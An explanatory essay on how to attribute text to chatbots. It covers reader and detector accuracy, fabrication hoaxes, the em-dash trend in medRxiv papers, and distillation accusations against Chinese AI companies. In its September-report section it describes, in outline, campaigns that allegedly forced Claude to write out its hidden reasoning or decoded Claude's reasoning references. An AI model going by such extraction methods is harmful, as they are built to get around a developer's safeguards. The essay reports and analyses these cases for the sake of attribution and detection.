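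Texts are not independent when they share something that makes the phrase more likely in all of them, such as a prompt, a template, or an editor who added the phrase to each. Paragraphs from the same essay are also not independent of each other.

A personal habit can even reverse the conclusion. The phrase might appear in 0.1% of people's texts because one person in 1,000 uses it in everything they write. If an author's ten texts all contain it, the chance of that result is 1 in 1,000 for a randomly chosen person. M uses the phrase in 10.5% of its texts, so its chance is about 1 in 6 billion if its texts are independent. The ten matches are therefore about 6 million times as probable if a person wrote the texts. Multiplying together a ratio of 105 for each text would seem to prove that M wrote them, but only because that calculation treats a person's texts as independent.

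## Cases of suspected fabrication

Accusations often begin when a reader notices a familiar phrase or a lot of em dashes, becomes suspicious, and tells other people. Few begin with a likelihood ratio. Some readers are good at recognizing model-written text, while others do little better than chance. In the best-documented cases, other evidence established the fabrication, and style was at most a reason to look closer.

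### How well readers recognize chatbot text

In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) collected 150 short articles from American publications such as the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*. They had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or o1-pro (an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers) write a counterpart to each article from its title and subtitle, then asked readers which of the 300 articles were AI-written.

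Five readers who often used chatbots for writing and editing judged all 300 articles. Their majority vote was wrong only once, when they mistook an o1-pro article for human writing. They labeled none of the 150 human articles as AI-written, although a true error rate of up to about 2% could also have produced that result. Of the automatic detectors in the study, only Pangram did about as well.

Another four readers, who used chatbots rarely or only for other purposes, judged 60 of the articles. They recognized 57% of the AI-written ones but also mislabeled just over half of the human-written ones, so they did little better than chance. Their confidence still averaged 4 out of 5.

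Russell and colleagues selected the five readers for accuracy, so other people who often write with ChatGPT may not do as well. One had done very well in a pilot study. To find the other four, the team recruited ten professional writers and editors who frequently used chatbots, and gave them five articles that most of the pilot's readers had misjudged. Five of the ten passed, and four of those went on to judge at least 90% of the first 60 articles correctly. The other six failed the screening, though some may just have been unlucky on such a short, hard test. The remaining 240 articles were new to the selected readers, so their scores on those are a fair measure of their skill.

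Individually, the five were less reliable, which matters for a teacher who judges an essay alone, with no majority vote to correct a mistake. Each wrongly labeled between 1% and 12% of the human articles as AI-written. One took contractions and slang as signs of a human writer and so recognized only five of the 30 ordinary o1-pro articles. The team also had o1-pro write 30 articles using a guide to avoiding tics, which the team had compiled from the readers' own advice. The same reader recognized none of these, while the majority vote was right about all of them.

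The readers explained each decision, mentioning vocabulary in 53% of their explanations, sentence structure in 36%, and grammar or punctuation in 25%. They also noticed that the chatbots' quotations all sounded alike, and that journalists keep writing "says" where chatbots tend to write "notes" or "explains". About two-thirds of the GPT-4o and Claude articles contained an Emily or a Sarah, but only one reader noticed the names. The inexperienced readers were suspicious of any fancy word or neutral tone. People make more grammatical mistakes than chatbots, but these readers expected them to make fewer.

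Several of these clues have changed since 2024. Russell and colleagues' readers treated dashes as a sign of a human writer. By 2026, social media users were treating a single em dash as proof of AI, although the newest Claude and GPT models rarely use them. Lists of suspicious words have also become outdated. Experienced readers may be able to adapt. Three of the four readers who had never used Claude still recognized at least 29 of its 30 articles. But that result, from 2024 models, doesn't establish how well they would do with those of late 2026.

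### The freelancer nobody could find

In 2025 at least six publications ran articles by a freelance journalist called Margaux Blanchard, who probably does not exist. *Wired and Business Insider remove ‘AI-written’ freelance articles* (Tobitt, 2025) describes how this came to light. In August, Blanchard offered Jacob Furedi, editor of the new magazine *Dispatch*, an article about Gravemont, a former mining town in Colorado that had supposedly become a secret training ground for death investigators.

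Furedi thought at once that the pitch sounded like ChatGPT. One sentence has an em dash and uses a "not X, but Y" construction to describe workers who handle the dead "not as mourners, but as archivists of truth". But a real reporter might have used a chatbot to polish a real idea. The decisive problem was that the town in the pitch does not exist. Furedi asked to see the public records requests that Blanchard claimed to have made, and Blanchard ignored the question.

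Furedi alerted Press Gazette, a trade publication for journalists, which checked the articles already published. It could find no trace of many of the people quoted in them, such as a Chicago officiant said to specialize in online weddings. In a follow-up, *Wired says ‘AI-written’ story did not have ‘proper fact-check process’*, Tobitt reports that another editor made up an interviewee to show Blanchard what a good pitch needs, and Blanchard replied with a plan to interview that person.

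*Wired* published an article by Blanchard about couples who married inside games such as Minecraft. Its editors noticed nothing odd while working on it, but they became suspicious when Blanchard couldn't supply the details their payment system required and insisted on PayPal or a check. An editor then checked the article's style with two AI detectors, and both wrongly classified it as probably human. *Wired* concluded that the article was an AI fabrication only after looking more closely at the details of the story and receiving more emails from Blanchard.

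The evidence that Blanchard's articles were fabricated is much stronger than the evidence that AI wrote them. A nonexistent town and a series of untraceable interviewees are hard to explain innocently. The claim that AI wrote the articles is a plausible inference, but nobody has produced a prompt, a draft or a confession. The publications didn't need to prove that AI was used before removing the articles, because an invented interview is false whether a person or an AI wrote it.

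### The food-delivery whistleblower

In January 2026 an anonymous Reddit user, claiming to be a software engineer, accused an unnamed food-delivery company of calculating a "desperation score" for its drivers. The company supposedly stopped showing well-paid orders to drivers who had accepted bad ones. The post received 86,000 upvotes, and a screenshot got more than 36 million views on X. In Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit*, the reporter Casey Newton describes his attempt to confirm the story.

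The most useful stylistic clue was that the post was in good English, while the user's messages to Newton contained frequent spelling and usage mistakes. Other Reddit users noticed the same contrast between the post and the user's replies under it. This suggests that someone else, or a chatbot, had written or edited the post, but it doesn't show that the accusations were false. Commenters under Slashdot's *Viral Reddit Post About Food Delivery Apps Was an AI Scam* pointed out that a real whistleblower might have a chatbot rewrite a post so that the employer couldn't recognize the writer.

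According to Slashdot, *The Verge* tested the 586-word post with eight tools and got conflicting results. Copyleaks, GPTZero, Pangram, Gemini and Claude classified it as probably AI-written, ZeroGPT and QuillBot classified it as human, and ChatGPT's result was inconclusive. It would be wrong to count these results as independent votes, because detectors that rely on the same stylistic habits will tend to make the same mistakes.

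A fake employee badge exposed the hoax. When Newton asked for proof of identity, the user sent a photo of an Uber Eats badge. Newton uploaded it to Gemini, which can detect the watermark that Google's image generator adds to its pictures. The check indicated that Google AI had made or edited most or all of the image. Uber later confirmed that badges with the Uber Eats logo don't exist.

The user also sent an 18-page technical document full of charts and formulas, which fooled Newton at first. But it supported every accusation in the post, including some unrelated to its supposed subject. A former engineer at a ride-sharing company found several mistakes in it and told Newton that companies describe experiments in narrowly focused documents and don't put sinister plans in writing. This was also a judgment about style, but it relied on knowing how such documents normally read and would have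 applied equally to a forgery by a person. When Newton asked for a name and a LinkedIn profile, the user ended the conversation and later deleted the account.

### Malicious code with a chatbot's habits

Security analysts have begun to look for chatbot tics in malicious software. In August 2025, Microsoft blocked a phishing campaign whose emails carried a file disguised as a PDF. The file contained an invisible business dashboard, and the attackers had encoded the harmful instructions as a long string of words such as "revenue" and "shares". Microsoft suspected that they had used AI, and used its own AI tool, Security Copilot, to examine the code. The tool's assessment was that a language model had very likely written it, based on five clues that included long descriptive names, an overcomplicated structure, and wordy comments in formal business language.

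This judgment is hard to assess because Microsoft's account doesn't include the rate at which Security Copilot wrongly attributes human-written malware to AI. Without that rate, a likelihood ratio can't be calculated. The attackers were also imitating business software, which could explain the formal comments. Microsoft offers no other evidence that a model wrote the code, but it could block the campaign based on other signs. For example, the emails had the same address as sender and recipient, and the file led to a domain already linked to phishing.

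Other cases involve more distinctive habits. Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) describes code from OtterCookie, malware used by a North Korean group, in which green check marks stand for successful requests and red crosses for errors. Some comments in the code, such as "For now, we will just report that manual start is needed", read like a programmer explaining a decision to a colleague.

Analysts have also attributed a malicious package to Claude. In *Threat actor uses AI to create a better crypto wallet drainer*, McCarty describes the package, which posed as a tool for JavaScript developers but stole cryptocurrency from its users. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the clues pointing to Claude included emoji, descriptive comments, the style of the documentation and a tendency to call code changes "Enhanced". The theft alone shows that the package was a fake, but attributing it to Claude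 would require comparing it with code by other chatbots, many of which also use emoji and write long comments.

AI-written code can also lack any obvious sign of its origin. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) describes VoidLink, a sophisticated set of hacking tools for Linux computers. The company's analysts first thought a team had built it over several months. Then a security mistake by the developer exposed planning documents showing that one person had directed an AI coding agent, which produced more than 88,000 lines of code in under a week. Analysts who look for emoji and chatty comments will mostly find careless users of AI, so the cases they report are weak evidence of how common AI-written malware is.

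### Faked chatbot transcripts

People can also fake transcripts or screenshots to attribute to a chatbot something it never wrote. There seems to be no documented case in which style exposed such a fake, and there are good reasons to expect few.

A chatbot is much easier to imitate than a person. Zeng and Nini found that GPT-4o's imitations of real people seldom fooled methods for verifying authorship, but a forger who wants to imitate a chatbot can use the chatbot itself. The forger asks it a question on the right subject, changes one sentence of the answer, and takes a screenshot. Almost all of the style is authentic, and the altered sentence is too little text for a classifier to judge. Even a forger who writes the whole answer by hand can follow a published list of tics.

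A transcript can also mislead even when every word in it is genuine. The user may have told the chatbot to play a villain or repeat a certain sentence, then cropped that instruction out of the screenshot. Because the model wrote the answer, a stylistic match would make the false impression more convincing.

Style might still expose a careless forger who imitates the wrong version of a chatbot. For example, an answer full of em dashes would be unusual for Claude Opus 5.5. But the hidden part of the conversation could have asked for em dashes, so the mismatch would only be a reason to demand better evidence. The best evidence would be the company's record of the conversation. Asking the chatbot the same question again is less conclusive, because it may answer differently each time and the company may have updated it since.

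### Disputed and false accusations

In May 2026, "The Serpent in the Grove" by Jamir Nazir, a writer from Trinidad and Tobago, won the Caribbean section of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. The win made it a contender for the overall prize, according to Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026). Social media users soon claimed that AI had written the story. They pointed to repetitive sentence structures and clichéd metaphors, according to BusinessDay's *Detection programs suggest Trinidadian writer’s short story was entirely computer-generated*. Dawn's *Short story contest marred by ‘AI allegations’* (2026) reports that others ran parts of the story through detectors, and that some thought the author's photo looked AI-generated. Repeating Islands' *Commonwealth short story winner accused of using AI* reports that Kevin Jared Hosein, a Trinidadian author and former winner of the overall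 prize, declared the prize "dead".

The stylistic clues were weak. Fiction writers repeat sentence structures on purpose, and clichéd metaphors long predate chatbots. To find out how strong the clues are, someone would have to count them in Nazir's earlier work and in similar stories from before ChatGPT. A detector's result would need the same kind of check, since a low error rate on American news articles doesn't guarantee a low one on Caribbean literary fiction.

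The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, investigated for a month. Farook (2026), in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update*, explains that the foundation used no AI detectors because it had concerns about consent and the ownership of unpublished work, and because it did not consider their results conclusive on their own. Instead, it interviewed all the regional winners about how they had written their stories and examined their drafts, notes and time-stamped documents. On June 22 the foundation announced it was satisfied that the winners had not used AI to write the stories, and it let the results stand.

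Drafts and notes are better evidence than a resemblance to chatbot prose because they show a story developing over time. They aren't conclusive either, since a determined cheat could have a chatbot write several drafts. The foundation also had a reputation to protect, and its statement doesn't include the documents, so outsiders have to trust its judgment. Still, nobody has shown that Nazir used AI, and the people who examined the drafts concluded that none of the winners had.

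Writers who use em dashes can also be wrongly suspected of using ChatGPT. In a collection of 32,324 medical papers from before ChatGPT's release, 1,368 had at least one em dash in their Discussion section. Anyone who treated the mark as proof of ChatGPT use would have been wrong about all 1,368.

Who gets wrongly accused depends on who is judging. In a study by Russell and colleagues, inexperienced readers mistook more than half of the articles by professional journalists for AI writing, often because of a neutral tone. Experienced readers made far fewer such mistakes, and they mentioned vocabulary in 31% of their explanations for them, usually because a journalist had used a word like "delve" or "crucial". Some automatic detectors wrongly flag a large share of writing by nonnative English speakers. Accused writers can seldom disprove the claim from the text itself and have to produce drafts,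 notes or earlier work, so honest writers who keep none of these have little to offer in their defense.

### What 69,632 papers can show

The medical papers come from Czuma (2026), *em—ergence of the em—dash*, which used em dashes to study a whole field and did not try to judge individual authors. Czuma took 69,632 papers from medRxiv, a website where health researchers post their work before peer review, and checked whether each Discussion section contained at least one em dash. Authors interpret their results in the Discussion, so it has more free-flowing prose than the rest of a paper. Czuma could not use PubMed, the usual source for such studies, because it strips out nearly all typographic punctuation. Czuma preregistered the study by depositing the analysis plan before calculating the results, so that no one could pick the most striking comparison afterwards.

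| Year | Papers | Discussions with an em dash |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 12,061 | 4.0% |
| 2021 | 11,367 | 4.6% |
| 2022 | 9,681 | 4.0% |
| 2023 | 10,281 | 4.4% |
| 2024 | 12,097 | 8.0% |
| 2025 | 14,145 | 20.3% |

Overall, the share rose from 4.2% before ChatGPT's release to 11.6% afterwards. Almost all of the increase came in 2024 and 2025, which is consistent with researchers adopting ChatGPT gradually.

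Czuma considered other explanations for the rise. The share was practically the same in the early and late pre-ChatGPT papers, so em dashes don't seem to have been coming into fashion already. In Acknowledgments it only went from 0.2% to 0.5%, whereas dashes inserted by medRxiv's software should have spread to every part of a paper. Over the same period, the share of abstracts with at least one of eight words typical of chatbots, including "delve" and "underscore", rose from 2.0% to 7.5%. A language model had helped compile the original list and included two words that weren't in the published source. Czuma replaced them, and the result hardly changed. In a companion study, *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026), Czuma also found that em dashes had become more common in press releases from the US Congress.

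Personal habits mostly average out across the collection, so it can show a change that no single paper could. Some researchers have always liked em dashes, but there is no reason five times as many of them would have posted papers in 2025 as in 2020. Something must have changed in how people write, and chatbots are the most likely cause, although Czuma cautions that the study can't prove it.

The em dash is nearly useless for judging a single paper. Czuma also compared 2025 papers with a declaration of AI use to 2025 papers without one. The Discussion contained an em dash in 32.1% of the papers with a declaration and 19.9% of those without. A test for em dashes would miss more than two-thirds of the papers with declared AI use and flag about a fifth of the rest. The likelihood ratio is only about 1.6. The true figure is probably higher, since some of the papers without a declaration must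 have been written with AI, and the program that searched for declarations made mistakes. The ratio is about 7.6 when papers from before ChatGPT are used as the comparison group, but this assumes that people writing without AI still use em dashes as rarely as they did then.

The count may also be losing its value as a measure of AI use. The share was 20.9% in the first four months of 2026, below the 23.5% that Czuma found for the third quarter of 2025. Researchers may have stopped adopting chatbots, but newer versions of ChatGPT also use fewer em dashes, so the share could level off or fall while AI use keeps growing. Tracking AI use over several years therefore requires following more than one tic.

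### When people write like chatbots

Some of the rise may come from people who wrote every word themselves. Yakura and colleagues' podcast study suggests that people pick up words that ChatGPT uses unusually often, and researchers who read a lot of chatbot text could pick up em dashes too. Czuma's checks can't rule this out, because these researchers would also use em dashes in the Discussion and have little use for them in the Acknowledgments.

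This makes it hard to estimate AI use from the share of papers with em dashes. Suppose that em dashes still appear in 4.2% of Discussions written without AI, as they did before ChatGPT, and in 32.1% of those written with it. About 58% of papers would then have to involve AI to produce the overall 20.3% in 2025. But if people who write without AI have picked up the habit and now use em dashes in 10% of Discussions, the estimate falls to 47%. Both estimates also assume that authors who declare AI use are typical of those who use it without declaring it, but those who declare it may well use it more heavily.

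People may also drop a habit because chatbots have it, as Juzek and Ward suspected of some participants who disliked "delve". A student who fears an accusation has good reason to avoid em dashes. If enough careful writers do this, em dashes will become rarer in honest work even if chatbots don't change.

An investigator judging a text from 2026 can't rely on human writing from 2021 as the comparison, because people's habits may have changed since. Recent writing would be a better match, but much of it may contain a chatbot's words. The safest comparison is with recent texts that people wrote under supervision, without access to a chatbot, but few collections of such texts will match the genre of the disputed one.

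## Claims that one model was built from another

People who suspect that a company trained its chatbot on a rival's answers can rarely see the training data, so the chatbot's style may be the only evidence available to them. Training on another model's answers changes how a model writes, but two models can also write alike for innocent reasons. The most detailed accusations of 2026 rest on account records rather than style.

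### What borrowed answers do to a model's style

Sun and colleagues fine-tuned two base models from different companies, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, on the same ChatGPT dialogues. As a result, a classifier's accuracy at distinguishing the two models fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where guessing would give 50%.

They also fine-tuned two copies of Qwen2.5 7B, one on answers from the post-trained version of Llama and the other on answers from the post-trained version of Gemma to the same prompts. A classifier could then tell the two copies apart 98.9% of the time, nearly as often as a classifier could tell Llama from Gemma (99.9%).

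These models had one stage of fine-tuning on one source of answers, while a company would mix many sources and then continue with preference tuning and reinforcement learning, which can add or remove tics. The 98.9% also measures how much the two copies differed from each other, but an accuser needs to know how often a classifier trained on Llama and Gemma would match each copy with the model it had learned from.

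Some distilled models write quite differently from their teachers. Modarres and colleagues could distinguish Llama 3.1 8B from its distilled version, which is half the size, 74.6% of the time, and Mistral NeMo was almost as easy to tell from its distilled version as two rival companies' chatbots are from each other. They could distinguish Llama 3.1 70B from Llama 3.3 70B, a later release of the same size, only 66.4% of the time. They conclude that "shared model lineage does not imply similar fingerprints." A model can therefore have been distilled from another even if the two don't sound alike.

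### The closest match may not be the source

To measure which models resemble each other, Sun and colleagues added Phi-4, an open model from Microsoft, to their five chatbots and left out one of the six at a time. They trained a classifier on the other five and used it to attribute the omitted model's answers to one of them. The classifiers attributed 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT, and also chose ChatGPT most often for Claude and Gemini.

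The resemblance to ChatGPT doesn't prove that all three companies trained on its answers, because only other evidence, such as release dates, can show which way any influence ran. When the team left out ChatGPT, the classifier attributed 55.9% of ChatGPT's answers to Phi-4, which can't have been the source because it came out months after the version of ChatGPT in the test. Any influence probably ran from ChatGPT to Phi-4, since Phi-4's training included a lot of synthetic data, meaning text written by models.

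The classifier attributed 76.0% of DeepSeek-V3's answers to Phi-4. Both models' technical reports appeared in December 2024, so there was little opportunity to train either model on the other's output. A common source is a more likely explanation for the resemblance. The classifier attributed most of Phi-4's own answers to ChatGPT or DeepSeek.

These percentages also don't measure how close a match is. Grok may have been only slightly more like ChatGPT than like the others.

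### Other reasons for a resemblance

At least five histories could make one chatbot write like another.

| Explanation | How it works | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct distillation | The developer trained on answers it collected from the other model | Records of the requests, or tics found only in one release of the other model |
| Shared synthetic data | Both developers used the same collection of model-written answers | A public dataset that both models resemble |
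| Chatbot text on the web | The base model learned from pages that people had written with a chatbot | The same tics in the base model, and in unrelated models trained on web text from the same period |
| Similar raters or AI judges | Both developers rewarded the same features | Tics that first grow during preference tuning |
| A shared starting model | Both developers post-trained the same base model | Closely matching parameters, if both models are public |

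Several of these can be true of one model. For example, DeepSeek used answers from its R1 model to train smaller models that started out as Qwen and Llama, and published the results. *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, notes that R1's documentation explicitly allows others to distill R1. A new model that writes like R1 may therefore have learned from it with DeepSeek's permission.

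Comparing successive versions of the suspected model can rule out some explanations. Suppose a classifier attributes 20% of a chatbot's texts to Claude before an alleged copying campaign, and 45% of the next version's texts after it. The increase could have causes other than copying, so the investigator should run the same test on chatbots whose developers nobody suspects. If their figure rose from 20% to 35% over the same period, 15 of the 25 points probably have a cause that affected all the chatbots, such as chatbot text on the web.

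Unusual shared habits are better evidence that one model was built from another than common ones are. Scholars tracing which manuscript a medieval scribe copied look for shared mistakes, since two scribes can both get a sentence right without seeing each other's work. Paech and colleagues found that lists of overused expressions are similar within a model family and differ between families, so an investigator could compare such lists. A habit that a company's models had for only one release, like Claude Opus 5's "is genuinely", would be especially useful if other chatbots of the time didn't share it.

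A chatbot introducing itself as ChatGPT or Claude is weak evidence that it was built from that model. The web is full of conversations in which chatbots give their names, and a model can learn to repeat those introductions. The lack of such an introduction is also weak evidence that a model was built independently, because a careful developer will remove these sentences from the training data, as the Olmo 3 team did with answers that mentioned other developers.

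### Anthropic's first accusations

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of training on Claude's answers without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes about 24,000 fraudulent accounts that had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic attributes over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly used services that resell it.

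The evidence concerns who sent the requests. Anthropic connected the accounts to the companies through IP addresses, request metadata and the infrastructure behind the requests. It says this data led to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated bursts. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

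Anthropic relied on its own records, so it did not need to show that any of the three companies' models wrote like Claude. If the records are accurate, they rule out most of the innocent explanations, because chatbot text on the web can't account for hundreds of coordinated accounts sending variations of one prompt. But outsiders have to trust Anthropic's description of those records, and Anthropic has an interest in the outcome. It competes with the accused companies and cites the campaigns to argue for limiting China's access to advanced chips.

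Records of requests also can't show how much Claude's answers changed a finished model. A stylistic comparison might help, but much of what the companies allegedly collected would leave few tics in ordinary prose. All three targeted Claude's reasoning, coding or use of software tools. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a scoring guide, using it as a reward model. A chatbot trained on those grades could learn to produce answers that Claude would grade highly without being trained on any sentence that Claude wrote.

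None of the three companies had publicly responded when TechInformed reported the accusations.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot released the model Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026. On July 22 Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused the company of using Claude Fable, then Anthropic's most powerful generally available model, to develop K3. He wrote on X, "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" (SiliconANGLE, *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI of copying Anthropic’s leading frontier*, 2026).

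Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that several AI experts criticized the government for giving no evidence. Some added that distillation wouldn't be theft of intellectual property anyway, because nobody holds the copyright in a model's output. That legal question is separate from the factual question of whether Moonshot trained on Claude's answers, since a court could decide that it did so legally.

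Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable had come out on July 1 and K3 on July 15, and joked that Moonshot must have trained a new frontier model in 15 days. Anthropic had actually launched Fable 5 on June 9, about five weeks before K3. That timing still makes it implausible that Moonshot built K3 on Fable's answers from the start. But a company could fine-tune a nearly finished model in a few weeks, and MiniMax's alleged switch within 24 hours suggests that a company can start collecting a new model's answers quickly. Moonshot could also have used answers from older versions of Claude.

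OpenAI was more cautious at first. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation* describes an interview in which the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained on OpenAI's outputs. A company in that position can search its records for suspicious accounts, which takes time, or compare K3's style with its own models' style, which would not rule out the other explanations for any similarity.

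In its first direct response to the American claims, China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States*, published by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. The second point is certainly true of distillation in general, and Anthropic itself acknowledges that AI companies routinely distill their own models into smaller ones.

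### Anthropic's September report

On September 10 Anthropic extended its accusations to seven Chinese companies. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives the number of exchanges for five of them. The totals cover different periods, so the last column divides each total by the number of days in its period, counting May to July as three full months.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
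|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | about 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | about 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | about 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | about 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | about 20,000 |

Most of the campaigns tried to extract Claude's reasoning, which Anthropic doesn't show to users in full. Alibaba allegedly added the same instruction to every request to make Claude write out its reasoning before the answer, then used the results to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly saved the coded reference that Claude returns in place of its reasoning, then got Claude to turn it back into text in a new conversation.

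This makes it hard for outside researchers to check the accusations by comparing styles. They could compare Qwen's answers with Claude's, but the alleged copying mainly concerned reasoning, and they have no legitimate way to see Claude's full reasoning. Anthropic could make that comparison, but its report doesn't include one. Zhipu also allegedly had Claude clean up the reasoning it had collected, which could have removed some of the original stylistic habits and added others.

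In one campaign before the release of GLM-5.3, Zhipu allegedly had one American company's best model solve computer security problems and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers. If so, GLM-5.3 could resemble the model that solved the problems more than it resembles Claude, even though Anthropic's records show that Claude helped to train it.

Account records have gaps too. SenseTime allegedly bought some of its transcripts from vendors, who got them from services that log their users' conversations with Claude. Anthropic might have the original conversations in its records, but nothing in them would identify SenseTime. Anthropic had other evidence, because SenseTime also used Claude to write its distillation software and to start and monitor training. Without such evidence, a stylistic match might be the only sign that a company had trained on purchased transcripts. Resellers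 can also obscure which company sent a request. Some of the accounts that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

The case against MiniMax in this report is more indirect. Anthropic says that MiniMax used a shell company to set up a service that resells only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and infers that the service was meant to collect users' conversations for training. This inference is plausible, but a company could also run such a service to make money.

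The report supports only part of what Kratsios said about K3. It accuses Moonshot of training on Claude's reasoning, but says the campaigns targeted Claude's Opus models. Its only distillation case involving Fable is about Zhipu, which targeted the model but gave up because of the model's safeguards. The government may have had other information, but has not published any.

Moonshot declined to comment on the September report, and DeepSeek did not answer a request Bloomberg sent outside office hours, according to 林. Anthropic's head of threat research, Jacob Klein, told Bloomberg that Anthropic also uses distillation to improve its models, and objected only to companies doing it without authorization. Shortly before the report, China's Ministry of Commerce had dismissed similar accusations by American security agencies as groundless and accused the United States of trying to monopolize the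 AI industry.

On September 30 OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distilling OpenAI's models on a large scale. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports the accusation but gives no supporting evidence. If OpenAI and Anthropic each have records of separate campaigns by Moonshot, the two accusations strengthen each other. They would be less independent if both companies relied on the same list of suspicious accounts.

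### When the answer comes from another company's model

The September report also accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of sometimes passing off Claude's answers as their own models'. Anthropic says that in one ten-day period, Moonshot used 5,380 fraudulent accounts to forward Claude almost 300,000 requests from customers who thought they were using Kimi.

This complicates any stylistic comparison that relies on a company's online service. Researchers who sent prompts to Kimi during those ten days might have received some answers from Claude. A classifier would have correctly recognized Claude's style, and the researchers might have concluded that Moonshot had trained Kimi on Claude's answers. They couldn't have determined from the style alone whether Kimi had learned to write like Claude or Claude had written the text.

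Because Moonshot publishes K3's parameters, researchers could run the model on their own computers and check whether it writes like Claude. If it does, the resemblance comes from the model itself. If only the online service writes like Claude, somebody may be forwarding requests to Claude. Few researchers have the hardware to run a model of K3's size, but they could also compare responses from several companies that host it.

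The same comparison can protect customers. Anthropic says the forwarded requests included working passwords and internal code from major Chinese companies, sent by an engineer who could not have known they would reach an American company. 林 advises businesses to ask a supplier which companies process their requests and when it switches to another model.

### Testing a service against the model it advertises

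A company that sells access to a model can save money by running a smaller model or a compressed copy under the same name. Checking for this is easier than finding the source of an anonymous text, because a customer can choose the prompts and ask for as many answers as needed.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025) call their approach model equality testing. Sun and colleagues describe it as a statistical test of whether sets of outputs come from identical models. The tester needs one set of answers from the service and another from a trusted copy of the advertised model. Even the right model can answer the same prompt differently, so the test has to compare the sets as a whole instead of looking for an exact match.

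A standard way to do this is to measure how similar the answers are within each set and between the two sets:

difference = average similarity within set 1 + average similarity within set 2 − 2 × average similarity between the sets

If both sets of answers come from the same model, answers from different sets should be about as similar as answers from the same set, and the difference will be close to zero. Sun and colleagues measured the word overlap between answers to the same prompt on a scale from 0 to 1. It averaged 0.660 for two answers from the same chatbot and 0.499 for two from different chatbots. The difference for two different chatbots would therefore be about 0.660 + 0.660 − 2 × 0.499, or 0.322.

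The difference will rarely be exactly zero even when both sets of answers come from the same model, so the tester has to find out how large it could be by chance. One way is to mix the two sets of answers to each prompt, divide them at random into two new sets, and calculate the difference again. The tester repeats this 1,000 times. If only five of the random divisions give a difference at least as large as the original, chance is an unlikely explanation.

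A service can fail this test without cheating. It might use a different temperature from the trusted copy, which changes how randomly the model chooses each token. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize which of five temperatures a model had used, and it was right 37.9% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. That accuracy is too low to say much about one answer, but a test on hundreds of answers could detect the difference. A hidden instruction or a recent update could also change the answers. A failed test shows that the service's answers differ from the trusted copy's, so the tester still has to find out why.

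To identify which model is actually answering, the tester can send the same prompts to every likely candidate. With such data, the averaging method that Modarres and colleagues used on rewritten passages also helps distinguish closely related models. It raised their accuracy from 66.4% to 73.3% for Llama 3.1 70B versus Llama 3.3 70B, and from 77.9% to 88.5% for Gemma 2 versus its distilled student.

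Occasional forwarding is harder to catch. If a service sends a random 1% of its requests to another model, a tester needs about 300 requests for a 95% chance that at least one answer comes from that model. Nearly all the other answers would come from the advertised model, so the average difference between the service's answers and the advertised model's would be tiny.

A service can also choose which requests to forward. Anthropic says that DeepSeek looked for signs that a request came from a coding tool such as Claude Code or OpenCode, then forwarded the requests of selected users. A tester who asked DeepSeek ordinary questions through its website could have sent thousands without getting an answer from Claude. To detect such forwarding, a tester has to use the same tools and tasks as real customers.

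Testers also need a trusted copy of the model for comparison. They can download the parameters of an open model, but for a closed model such as Claude, the best available comparison is the developer's own service. Comparing against that service can show whether a reseller is cheating, but it can't reveal that the developer has quietly changed the model unless someone saved answers from before the change.

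### Guessing who made an unnamed model

Companies sometimes test a model in public under a codename before they announce it, and users try to guess who made it. Like someone checking a paid service, these users can choose the prompts and compare the answers with those of known models.

However, the codenamed model is never among the known ones. At best, it will resemble its maker's previous release, and some companies change their models a great deal between releases. It may also resemble a competitor's model more than any of its maker's own. Grok-2, for example, might have seemed to do so if it had appeared under a codename.

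A guess about which company made an unnamed model is more convincing when the model shares unusual habits with several of that company's known models and competitors' models lack those habits. The company can still hide some of these habits, for instance by telling the model to avoid markdown or to give a false name. Evidence unrelated to style, such as an error message that mentions a company's software, may be more reliable.

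Most codenamed models are later released under their real names, so people can check their guesses about which model it was. This makes codenames a useful test of attribution methods, but only if people record their guesses in advance and count the wrong ones too. Otherwise, a few famous correct guesses can hide how often a method fails.
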